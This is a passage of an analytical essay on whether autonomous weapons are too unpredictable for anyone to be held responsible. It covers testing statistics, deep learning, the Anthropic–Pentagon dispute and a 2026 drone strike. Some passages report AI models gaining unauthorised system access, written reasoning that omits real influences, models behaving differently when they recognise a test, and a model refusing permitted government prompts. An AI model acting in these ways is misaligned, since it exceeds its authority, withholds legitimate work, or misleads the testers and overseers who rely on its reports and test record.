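The best-known example is the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 in which the US Air Force and DARPA let learned models fly dogfights. Its core safety system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. The engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022, according to The Air Current. The models had learned to fight in billions of simulations, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, and the team flew 21 test missions before the first dogfight. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed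 over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during those flights, and that the X-62A later came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board but never had to intervene in the dogfights, FlightGlobal reports, citing DARPA.

The flights alone would prove very little. If all 21 missions went without a serious failure, the trial formula would give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13 per cent, and the software kept changing, so the flights can't support even that bound. According to Space War, DARPA's programme manager told reporters that the live flights differed in some ways from the simulations. The case for letting an untested model fly the aircraft therefore rested mainly on the unchanged safety system and the pilots who could take over.

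Engineers like this approach because it takes far fewer trials. Suppose that the munition dives after a vehicle leaving the square in at most 1 per cent of flights, and that a software fence fails to stop at most one such dive in 1,000. If the two events are independent, an attack outside the square happens in at most one flight in 100,000. Testing this directly would take 299,572 flights without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take 299 and 2,995 trials, at slightly lower overall confidence. The Department of Defense lets testers accept weaker evidence about a learned model if a validated monitor checks it at run time.

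The multiplication is invalid if one cause can defeat both parts. An enemy who fakes the satellite signal could lead the munition out of the square while the fence still calculates a position inside it. The monitor can also fail, so testers have to check that it detects trouble in time, that the handover is safe, and that the simple controller can cope with the situation when it takes over.

The X-62A's limits concerned safe flight, and its weapons were simulated. Software can easily check altitude, speed or position because sensors measure them directly, but no sensor measures whether somebody is a civilian or is trying to surrender. To overrule the munition about the tractor, a monitor would have to recognise tractors better than the munition does, and engineers would then have to test the monitor too.

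With these limits, the deployer still can't say what the munition will attack inside the square, but she can ask the narrower question of what is there for it to attack. There are hardly any civilians in Miller's trenches. If the square contains two farms, the limits guarantee that the munition will not destroy both, and she has to rely on error rates for the remaining risk. An army could shrink the square until it contains no farms, but a smaller square will also contain fewer tanks.

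### Reliable for whom, and where

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a forest, and more often still in a desert, but a trained marine who keeps the sand out may get better results there than a novice gets in a laboratory. One should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user.

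This is a good objection to anyone who declares autonomous weapons reliable or unreliable in general. But the rifle comparison fits some weapons better than others. A marine can clear sand out of a rifle during a battle, whereas the munition's deployer can do nothing to fix it after launch. Her skill matters only in choosing the place, the time and the limits, though it matters a great deal there, as the example of the road with few tanks shows.

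Users can also take a weapon outside the conditions in which it proved reliable. The Department of Defense says the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other static targets until aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The crews could watch the results and adjust. If a unit found a similar new use for the autonomous munition, the old test results would no longer apply, and the munition could not adjust as the crews did.

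Conroy (2024) said on a Red Cross conference panel that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gave the automatic guns that defend ships as an example. She added that how predictable a weapon must be is probably subjective and varies with an organisation's military aims. In her view, commanders must understand a weapon well enough to vouch for what it does once they can no longer intervene.

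Testers can check whether they do. The Department of Defense's manual requires an evaluation of how well users can predict what a system will do, including after it has left its operating envelope. For the munition, testers might show an officer a hundred scenes from the square, ask her which vehicles the munition would attack, and compare her answers with what it does. An officer who had never heard about the tractors could still get 98 right, so the testers would have to score the civilian vehicles separately.

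## Whether deep learning strengthened the claim

Testers can give an officer that exam because the munition's only task is to pick out armoured vehicles in pictures. Engineers were already building weapons for this task when Sparrow wrote in 2007, but the software has changed twice since then. After 2012, deep neural networks became the standard way to recognise objects in pictures. Interest then spread to general-purpose models, which take instructions in ordinary language. Wood and Rebera date the second change to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

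| | Recognisers of Sparrow's day | Deep vision networks | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Good on known vehicles in known conditions | Higher | Depends on the task, so there is no single figure |
| Listing failure modes in advance | Partly possible | Harder | Hardest |
| Reading a decision | Usually possible | Not from the weights | Not from the weights, and the model's written reasons can mislead |
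| Range of situations | A few types of target | Wider, but still one task | Almost anything an instruction can describe |

### Stored pictures and shapes

According to Sparrow, the SLAM-ER cruise missile could "choose a target" once it reached its area of operations, but this overstates its autonomy. By contemporary accounts, planners loaded a reference image before launch, and the missile searched for a match in the view from its infrared seeker. LOCAAS, which never entered service, was designed to be more autonomous. Its laser radar was to measure the shapes of objects on the ground, and the weapon would then set its warhead to one of three configurations, depending on the type of target.

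Sparrow gives no accuracy figures for either weapon. Public evidence on comparable software comes from MSTAR, a collection of radar pictures of military vehicles that the US government released in the 1990s. In 2016 Sizhe Chen and colleagues trained a deep network to tell ten of its vehicle types apart and compared it with several older methods. The older methods were right between 90 and 97 per cent of the time, and the network was right 99 per cent of the time. All these figures probably overstate the software's accuracy, because each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, so the background gave a clue to the vehicle's type.

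The older software was easier to read. If a program that compares shapes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, an engineer can overlay the two outlines and see where they match. She can also check beforehand which civilian vehicles resemble the stored shapes. Wood and Rebera call rule-based systems generally transparent, and accept that small learned models may be transparent too. But people can still miss a lot in rules they can read, as the Patriot's designers did.

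### Fewer errors, and less to learn from them

The gain in accuracy was larger for ordinary photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a deep network in an annual contest in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a picture, choosing from a thousand categories. The network missed 15.3 per cent of the objects, and the best entry from another team missed 26.2 per cent. The 2015 winner, also a deep network, missed 3.6 per cent.

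Fewer errors make individual attacks easier to foresee. Take again the handwritten rule that picks the wrong object in 30 per cent of attacks and the learned model that does so in 2 per cent. An officer who always predicts that the next attack will hit the right kind of object is correct 70 per cent of the time with the rule and 98 per cent with the model. Over 50 independent attacks, she should expect about 15 errors with the rule, and the standard deviation is

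√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.2,

so the total will usually lie between 9 and 21. With the model, she should expect one error and will usually see no more than three. The weapon that nobody can read is the more predictable one in this respect.

But rare errors are harder to study. In 300 test attacks, the rule would make about 90 errors, enough for testers to sort them into kinds and see which are common. The model would make about six. One of those might involve a tractor with a boom, and the testers would have to guess whether that error was a one-off or would recur often, because they can't work this out from the model's weights.

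Some of the improvement carries over to new pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a fresh set of test photographs for the same thousand categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but those that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones. This is mildly reassuring for an army choosing between two models. But the army can't use this result to predict how much accuracy either model will lose in snow, which changes the pictures much more than the second round of collecting did.

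Deep learning also made opaque models common. In 2007, people who worried about weapons with uninterpretable models were mostly worrying about the future, but companies now put recognition networks on cheap drones. This gives the premise some support, because opacity used to be rare and now affects weapons that armies use.

### Instructions in plain language

A general-purpose model can do far more than recognise objects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, can use tools to carry out tasks without continuing direction from its user. The court also lists as undisputed facts that such models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that this risk grows when they act with little supervision.

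Suppose an army puts a general-purpose model into the munition, and the deployer types: "Destroy enemy armour in this square, but don't attack anyone who is surrendering." The model's training probably included many pictures and descriptions of white flags, so it might spare the tank crew that the original munition would have killed. But the deployer now has to guess what the model will classify as surrender. One man may have his hands up while another climbs back into the turret, or what looks like a white flag may be a towel hung out to dry.

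Models that process words can also make mistakes that a simple recogniser can't. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to whatever labels a user types. CLIP correctly identified an apple, but when they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 99.7 per cent. A munition with this weakness might respond to a word painted on a farmer's trailer, and testers who had only worked with older recognisers would have had no reason to test for that.

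The number of new unlawful acts that become possible depends on what engineers let the model control. If it only supplies a score, the munition can still only search, dive or disarm itself, within the same limits on area and time. If the model can also redraw the square, extend the hour or give orders to other munitions, the deployer has many more possible acts to consider. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which a model that could only score pictures could not have done.

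General-purpose models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answer into questions and examining the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but if a munition dived at a tractor, an investigator couldn't assume that its written reasoning included the actual cause.

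Research from 2025 and 2026 also indicates that some general-purpose models act differently when they recognise a test. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of how such a model would behave in war, however many trials the testers ran.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers can predict some things about a general-purpose model before they have built it. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and training, the loss falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

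loss ∝ N^(−0.076).

Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. A developer can therefore train a few small models and use their losses to estimate that of a large one.

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities did not improve so smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who had seen only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this.

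Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a four-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, p⁴ goes from 0.01 to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.81, so the score seems to jump even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. Someone who had measured p on the small models could have predicted the improvement.

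This explains the jump, but the jump still matters. A munition that finds a tank and identifies it correctly but overlooks the white flag kills people who are surrendering, so a deployer cares about the equivalent of p⁴. Forecasts have also had mixed success. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models trained with a thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But in 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on many tasks and found that performance followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

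These surprises mostly affect people who are planning a model. The deployer gets a finished one, and testers can check whether it can add. Ganguli and colleagues also observe that, because people can give such a model almost any input, an ability or a flaw may stay hidden until somebody happens to try the right one. This matters more to the deployer, because a battlefield will supply inputs that testers had not tried.

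### How close these weapons come to Sparrow's

Sparrow was writing about machines that would have something like desires, beliefs and values, and would form and revise their beliefs themselves. He took the possibility seriously partly because several writers predicted conscious machines before the end of this century, though he remained agnostic about how autonomous such weapons would be. Vision networks made weapons harder to interpret but brought them no closer to the aircraft in his story, because the deep network in a drone is usually a classifier with fixed weights, which can't form or revise an aim.

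General-purpose models come somewhat closer. They can apply an order to circumstances it doesn't mention, and can give a reason for not carrying it out. That reason may not reflect any aim of the model's own, and Sparrow's argument needs more than a machine that produces plausible reasons. But such models can already refuse tasks. The California court describes how, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

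SLAM-ER could miss its target, but it could not refuse a mission, as a munition run by a deep learning model might. A mistaken refusal to attack will seldom be unlawful, though it could leave soldiers undefended. If the army then trains the model to refuse less often, the model may also refuse fewer unlawful orders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes general-purpose models, publicly disagreed with the Pentagon about using them in autonomous weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the court order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

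Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but says that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He adds that these weapons need proper oversight because they lack the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei went further and said that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved technically.

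An unreliable weapon can still be predictable, because an army that has measured its failure rate can predict the damage quite well. Amodei's statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far he thinks the models fall short of being reliable enough. In an email the court quotes, he told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If so, the company can name at least some of the ways Claude would go wrong and could warn a deployer about them.

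Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) interprets the dispute as more about ethical and legal principle than technical performance. That fits the restriction on surveillance, which Amodei defends by appealing to democratic values. But his case against using Claude in autonomous weapons is mainly technical, and it would weaken if the models improved. Anthropic had an interest in its reputation for safety, but it also risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it knew more about Claude's mistakes than its critics did.

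The Pentagon's answer was mostly about who makes the decisions. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes simple and common-sense, and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions. *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (ClickOrlando, 2026) reports that he also denied that the military wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Sparrow heard a similar assurance almost twenty years earlier from the manager of the US Army's robotics programme, who insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow expected the speed of combat and weak radio links to gradually undermine such assurances.

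Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a more practical objection. SecurityWeek quoted him as saying that Anthropic had been willing to grant exceptions for particular scenarios, such as a drone swarm. He thought this unworkable because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable complaint about a contract, but the same uncertainty is a problem for testers, who can't test a model in uses that nobody has thought of yet.

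None of these replies shows that Claude is reliable enough to choose targets by itself. According to the court order, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in a meeting on 24 February and said that other suppliers had never raised them. A defence official later told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This makes clear whom the Pentagon means to hold responsible, but not whether the operator could have foreseen what the software would do.

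When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled most of this unlawful, calling it retaliation for the company's criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it doing agreed tasks. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit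 Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The judges' disagreement bears on who can predict a model's behaviour, although they weren't deciding whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it's running in a national security system, so the company couldn't secretly change a version already in use. But it could train new restrictions into the next version, and a buyer who can't read the weights would have to find them by testing. SLAM-ER's planners didn't have to discover the reference picture that way, because they loaded it themselves.

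### Which uncertainty grew

For a frozen recogniser with one task, deep learning lowered the uncertainty about individual attacks, at least in conditions like those of the tests. Testers can still measure the failure rate by counting failures, as they could in 2007. But deep learning raised the uncertainty about failure modes, because engineers can no longer look through a set of stored shapes for civilian vehicles that resemble a tank.

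General-purpose models raise that uncertainty further and make the failure rate harder to know. Testers can measure a failure rate for armoured vehicles over dry farmland in daylight, but not for every order a commander may type over the next 20 years. If the army approved the model only for a short list of orders, testers could measure a rate for each one.

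## Whether knowing the risk counts as foreseeing the act

A commander who gives a general-purpose model an untested order has no failure rate to go by, but she can know this. Some philosophers and military writers think that if she knows a weapon is unpredictable, she also knows that it may kill people unlawfully, and that knowing this counts as foreseeing such killings.

### Firing through a closed door

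Suppose a man fires a rifle through the closed door of a house and kills someone. He couldn't predict whether he would hit anyone, but nobody would accept that as an excuse, because not being able to see through the door was a reason not to fire. Predicting an event means being able to say that it will happen, or at least how likely it is, but foreseeing it, in the sense that matters for blame, may only require recognising it as a real possibility at the time. The four-step argument moves from a lack of prediction in step 1 to a lack of foresight in step 2 as if they were the same.

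This objection is awkward for defenders of the unpredictability premise because stronger evidence for the premise weakens their position. If they convince every army that nobody can say what autonomous weapons will do, they will also have warned every deployer of the risk. An officer would then have an excuse only if she had good reason to think her own weapon was an exception.

Even a deployer who doesn't know the failure rate can make some estimate. Take the one who knows only that between one attack in a thousand and one in five will hit the wrong object. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance that her next attack goes wrong is the average, about 10 per cent. If she treats each doubling of the rate as equally likely, which gives more weight to low rates, the chance is

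(0.2 − 0.001) / ln(0.2 / 0.001) ≈ 0.04.

She has no good reason to prefer either method, so she can't determine the real error rate from either figure. But if she launched 50 of these munitions, she should have expected about two errors on the lower estimate and five on the higher, so she could hardly claim to be surprised when one of them hit a tractor.

### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

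Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, the harm its failures cause and who bears that harm. For a weapon, this would include how reliably it must avoid non-combatants. Public authorities would regulate the weapon's design and manufacture, engineers would build it to the required level, and commanders would use it only in the conditions it was meant for. Each of them can fail separately. For example, if a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, the driver is responsible, but if the bridge falls because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. If the engineer met the legal standard and couldn't have known that it was too lax, the responsibility is public.

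The level can be lower than perfection. Simpson and Müller allow that it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If so, they think nobody would be to blame for those deaths, because people aren't to blame for failing to do what morality doesn't require. Someone could still be responsible in a weaker sense, just as a drug company may owe compensation to a patient harmed by a known side effect even though it was right to sell the drug.

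Supporters of the known-risk objection may not welcome this, because whoever set the level of acceptable risk foresaw roughly how many people would die and is still not to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap", but it exists because people foresaw the deaths and were justified in accepting the risk. So foreseeing deaths is not enough to make someone blameworthy, even if it is necessary.

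Simpson and Müller also set conditions. The weapon must put the other side's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers below face a new danger, that the dam will collapse, but they still benefit if their total risk of drowning falls.

To apply the first condition, an army needs to know a munition's failure rate. Suppose human crews on the same mission would hit civilian vehicles in 3 per cent of attacks. A munition that does so in 2 per cent passes. If its rate is known only to be between 0.1 and 20 per cent, nobody can say whether it passes. So Simpson and Müller have a good answer for a deployer who knows the rate but not which attack will go wrong. If the deployer doesn't know the rate, their conditions are mainly a reason not to launch.

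### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to take the blame for what unpredictable weapons do. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept Sparrow's claim that a truly autonomous machine's choices can't be traced to its programmers or commanders. They propose that a president or general publicly sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. A ship's captain already answers for her officers' misconduct, even when its causes can't be clearly traced to her.

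Champagne and Tonkens distinguish the signer from a scapegoat because she must be informed and willing, whereas scapegoats don't usually volunteer. If somebody forces her to sign, the responsibility arguably passes to that person. If nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't deploy the machines.

The general learns nothing about the weapon by signing. An insurer can likewise agree to pay for fires without foreseeing which houses will burn, or why. The proposal therefore challenges step 3 of the argument, not step 2, by making it fair to blame someone who didn't foresee the act. It could still improve foresight indirectly, since a general who might go to prison for the machines' mistakes would want to see the test results before signing. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and the answers would also be some evidence of how predictable officers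 think these weapons are.

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard objected that the responsibility that comes with an office may be in name only. They describe a more personal commitment, the "moral gambit", in which someone who designs or deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may do things nobody predicted, hopes that it won't, and accepts the blame if it does. She has to understand the weapon well and take the gamble freely, so the gambit can't be an order or part of her job description.

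Taddeo and Blanchard think it would be unfair to impose this responsibility on her, because no amount of information would let her foresee everything the weapon might do. On their view, then, knowing that a weapon is unpredictable doesn't count as foreseeing what it does, and her willingness to accept responsibility has to make up for the foresight she lacks.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that aren't meant to kill, because with lethal weapons the deployer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and even soldiers who accept that the enemy may kill them don't accept being killed because an enemy officer gambled on how her own weapon would behave. This brings Taddeo and Blanchard closer to the known-risk objection than they first appear. If the gamble is wrong because the deployer knows the danger, she has foreseen enough to be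 blamed for taking it, even if she didn't foresee the particular death.

Having to foresee everything a weapon might do is also a very demanding standard, and people who fire artillery would fail it too. They have in mind weapons that adapt, but they add in a note that fixed limits such as range and payload can restrict what such a weapon does. The hypothetical munition has a frozen model and a small warhead, and it is confined to a square and a time limit. Its deployer is still gambling with lives, but perhaps no more than an officer who orders mortar fire.

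### An institution's choice

Filler makes a more severe version of this argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter that the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies published in May 2026. Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and denies that the technology itself creates one. The centre belongs to the Pentagon, but the views are Filler's own.

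Filler agrees with the critics that AI systems may not be predictable enough. But because the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, he concludes that an army may not use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the place where it would be used, and that those who authorise it anyway are culpable. He adds that commanders have a duty to learn the limits of the training data, the ways the system fails, and how it might change over time. In his view, a commander who can't explain when the system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate an attack to it, and if she does so anyway, her ignorance is part of her wrongdoing.

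This deals well with the lieutenant who receives an untested munition, because somebody chose to give it to her. But "any" gap is too strong, because a weapon can pass honest and thorough tests and then fail in a way that none of them revealed. Testing has to stop at some point, so there may have been no negligence. The army deliberately accepted some unknown failures, but it does that with every weapon it buys.

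Caution can't always mean not using the weapon. Filler himself argues that a commander may also do wrong by keeping to a slower and less discriminating human process when a tightly constrained AI system could have spared civilians. Such a commander foresees deaths whichever option she chooses and has to compare them, which requires knowing more than that the weapon is unpredictable.

### What a general warning leaves out

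One reply to the known-risk objection is that knowing something may go wrong is different from foreseeing the particular kind of wrong that occurs. Simpson and Müller's contrast between two cases of children who killed supports this reply. The parents of the ten-year-old boys in Britain surely knew that children do unpredictable things. If that were enough for foresight, they would have foreseen a murder. The militia leaders in Uganda knew something much more specific.

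The munition is more like the armed children. It carries a warhead and only searches for targets to dive at, so a deployer who knows that it makes mistakes also knows roughly what they will be like. It may blow up the wrong people. The reply is more convincing for a general-purpose model that controls a map, a radio and other munitions. Such a model might pass a made-up sighting to an artillery battery, which then shells a school. An officer warned only that the model could be unpredictable might never have thought of that.

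Another reply is that a warning about everything guides no decision. Return to the army with 20 autonomous weapons, of which 5 would surprise people in war. If all 20 carry a label saying "may behave unpredictably", an officer who picks one at random has a 25 per cent chance of getting a bad one, and reading its label doesn't change that. If testers label only the weapons they have doubts about, say the 5 bad ones and 1 good one, then a label means that the weapon is bad with probability

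5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.83.

An officer can act on the second label by choosing a different weapon, but the first doesn't help her choose between weapons or decide whether to attack at noon or dusk. She will probably stop reading the first label if the army prints it on everything.

But even the useless-looking label matters when she decides whether to use such a weapon at all, and where. The munition can't kill a civilian unless one is within reach of an explosion, so

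P(it kills a civilian) ≤ P(a civilian is within reach).

This holds however badly the model performs. The right-hand side may be tiny over Miller's empty trenches, but it is close to 1 over a village, so the limit doesn't help her there. So a warning that the weapon may attack anything is quite a good reason to keep it away from villages.

### Knowledge in several heads

The known-risk objection assumes that a deployer knows the risk, but that knowledge may be divided among several people, as it was in the tractor case. Philosophers have long discussed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for a harm to which many people contributed. The problem applies to knowledge as well as to actions. Oimann lists confusing responsibility gaps with this problem as one reason writers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

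Suppose 6,000 civilian vehicles passed under the munition's camera in tests, and it wrongly attacked 60 of them, or 1 per cent. Only 100 of the vehicles had long booms, but the munition attacked 20 of those. The army tells the commander only the 1 per cent figure. It is harvest time, and she knows that ten farm vehicles are at work in her square. If there are no tanks about, each vehicle passes under the camera once and the errors are independent, she will put the chance that the munition attacks one of them at

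1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10.

The tester knows that the rate is 20 per cent for vehicles with booms and about 0.7 per cent for the rest. If six of the ten have booms, the chance is really

1 − 0.8⁶ × 0.993⁴ ≈ 0.75.

Between them, the tester and the commander had all the facts they needed to work this out. The tester could have done so if he had known about the harvest. The commander foresaw a one-in-ten risk, but the risk he took was actually three in four.

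Taddeo and Blanchard explain how this can happen in a real army. Junior people who know the technology and the place may understand the risks better than their superiors do, and details are likely to get lost as reports go up the chain of command. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a practical problem that armies could solve. In the example, a table of errors by type of vehicle would solve it. If commanders had to know how their systems fail, as Filler demands, somebody would have to send them that table.

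Divided knowledge may therefore excuse a particular commander, especially if she asked about the munition's errors and got an honest but incomplete answer, but it doesn't excuse one who has the table.

Sharing information is harder when nobody knows which facts are relevant. If the tester has a thousand facts about the munition's errors and the commander has a thousand about her square, there are a million possible pairs, and the danger may come from just one of them. A computer could compare the two lists if both used the same headings, but probably neither list has a heading for a half-raised boom with the sun behind it.

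### What each kind of ignorance excuses

None of these replies helps a deployer who knows the weapon's failure rate and failure modes but not which attack will go wrong. She has the relevant kind of mistake in mind, and she can use the numbers to choose when and where to deploy it. No one withheld the important information from her, so she is in the same position as Sparrow's artillery officer.

If she doesn't know the failure rate, the complaint about useless warnings is partly right. She can't compare the expected civilian deaths with the military gain, or tell whether the munition is safer than human crews. This might excuse her for expecting two deaths when there were ten. But she knows she doesn't have the number, so it doesn't excuse her for treating the rate as zero and launching over a village. If the testers had the number and didn't pass it on, the division of knowledge may excuse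 her, but the testers still foresaw the size of the risk.

The reply that she didn't foresee this kind of wrong matters most when she doesn't know the failure modes. It succeeds only if a warning about wrong targets wouldn't bring anything like the act to mind, and if the designers and testers hadn't thought of it either. Under most descriptions, the reply fails for the attack on the tractor, because the weapon mistook a large civilian vehicle for a military one. It might succeed for the invented sighting that leads to the shelling of a school, at least the first time. Pooling knowledge wouldn't help there, because nobody would have known that this failure was possible. She would still have known that she was using a machine whose failures nobody had explored, so people could blame her for taking that risk without claiming that she foresaw the shelling.

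### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone descended towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city ten to twenty kilometres from the front, hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage concluded that software had chosen the object to hit, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

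The deaths and their location are well established, as is the presence of a capable computer in similar drones. According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times investigation, reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the small computer in each, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

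The rest depends on what Ukrainian officials and experts say they found. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the software had learned to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are the first victims") points out that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone without them could be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, but it comes from one side in the war, and Outlook India notes that the assessment doesn't rest on any public Russian confirmation.

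Investigators inferred from this evidence that operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, that the software picked its own target on the last stretch, probably a propane tank, and that the drone failed to get around the building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reported that she said this would be so only if the findings were confirmed.

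Even if they are right, it is debatable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the US directive. If the operators selected that station's tanks as a specific group of targets, the drone was like a missile that homes in on a column its operator has chosen. If they only sent it to an area to attack any propane tank it found, it was autonomous.

If the reconstruction is correct, the operators could have known that there would be people at a petrol station in a city, and that a drone exploding there might kill them whichever tank the software chose. They could also have known that a drone steering by camera among buildings will sometimes hit one. They couldn't have known which tank the software would choose, that the drone would hit that particular wall, or who would be standing nearby, but a gunner can't foresee details of that sort either.

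The people who built the drone probably knew different things from those who launched it, but this matters less than it did with the tractor. Whoever trained the software to attack propane tanks could expect many of them to be near civilians, even without knowing which city the drone would go to. The operators chose the station, so they could expect people to be there even if they didn't know how the software recognised a propane tank. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so those who sent this one presumably also knew it was experimental.

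Rzeczpospolita quotes Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, as saying that machines are deciding to strike. It also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who called the drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both descriptions can be right, but if Kushnikov's is, somebody decided which objects the drone would learn to track.

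An attack on an ice-cream van, for reasons that nobody could find in the drone's weights, could have been a better example for the premise. The operators would then have had a more plausible claim that they couldn't have foreseen this kind of mistake, but nothing reported about 6 July resembles that. Even if they had sent the drone to a military fuel depot and it had flown on into the city and dived at a gas cylinder behind a café, anyone who knew what it had learned to attack could have foreseen the strike, unless they had good reason to trust a limit on how far it could stray.
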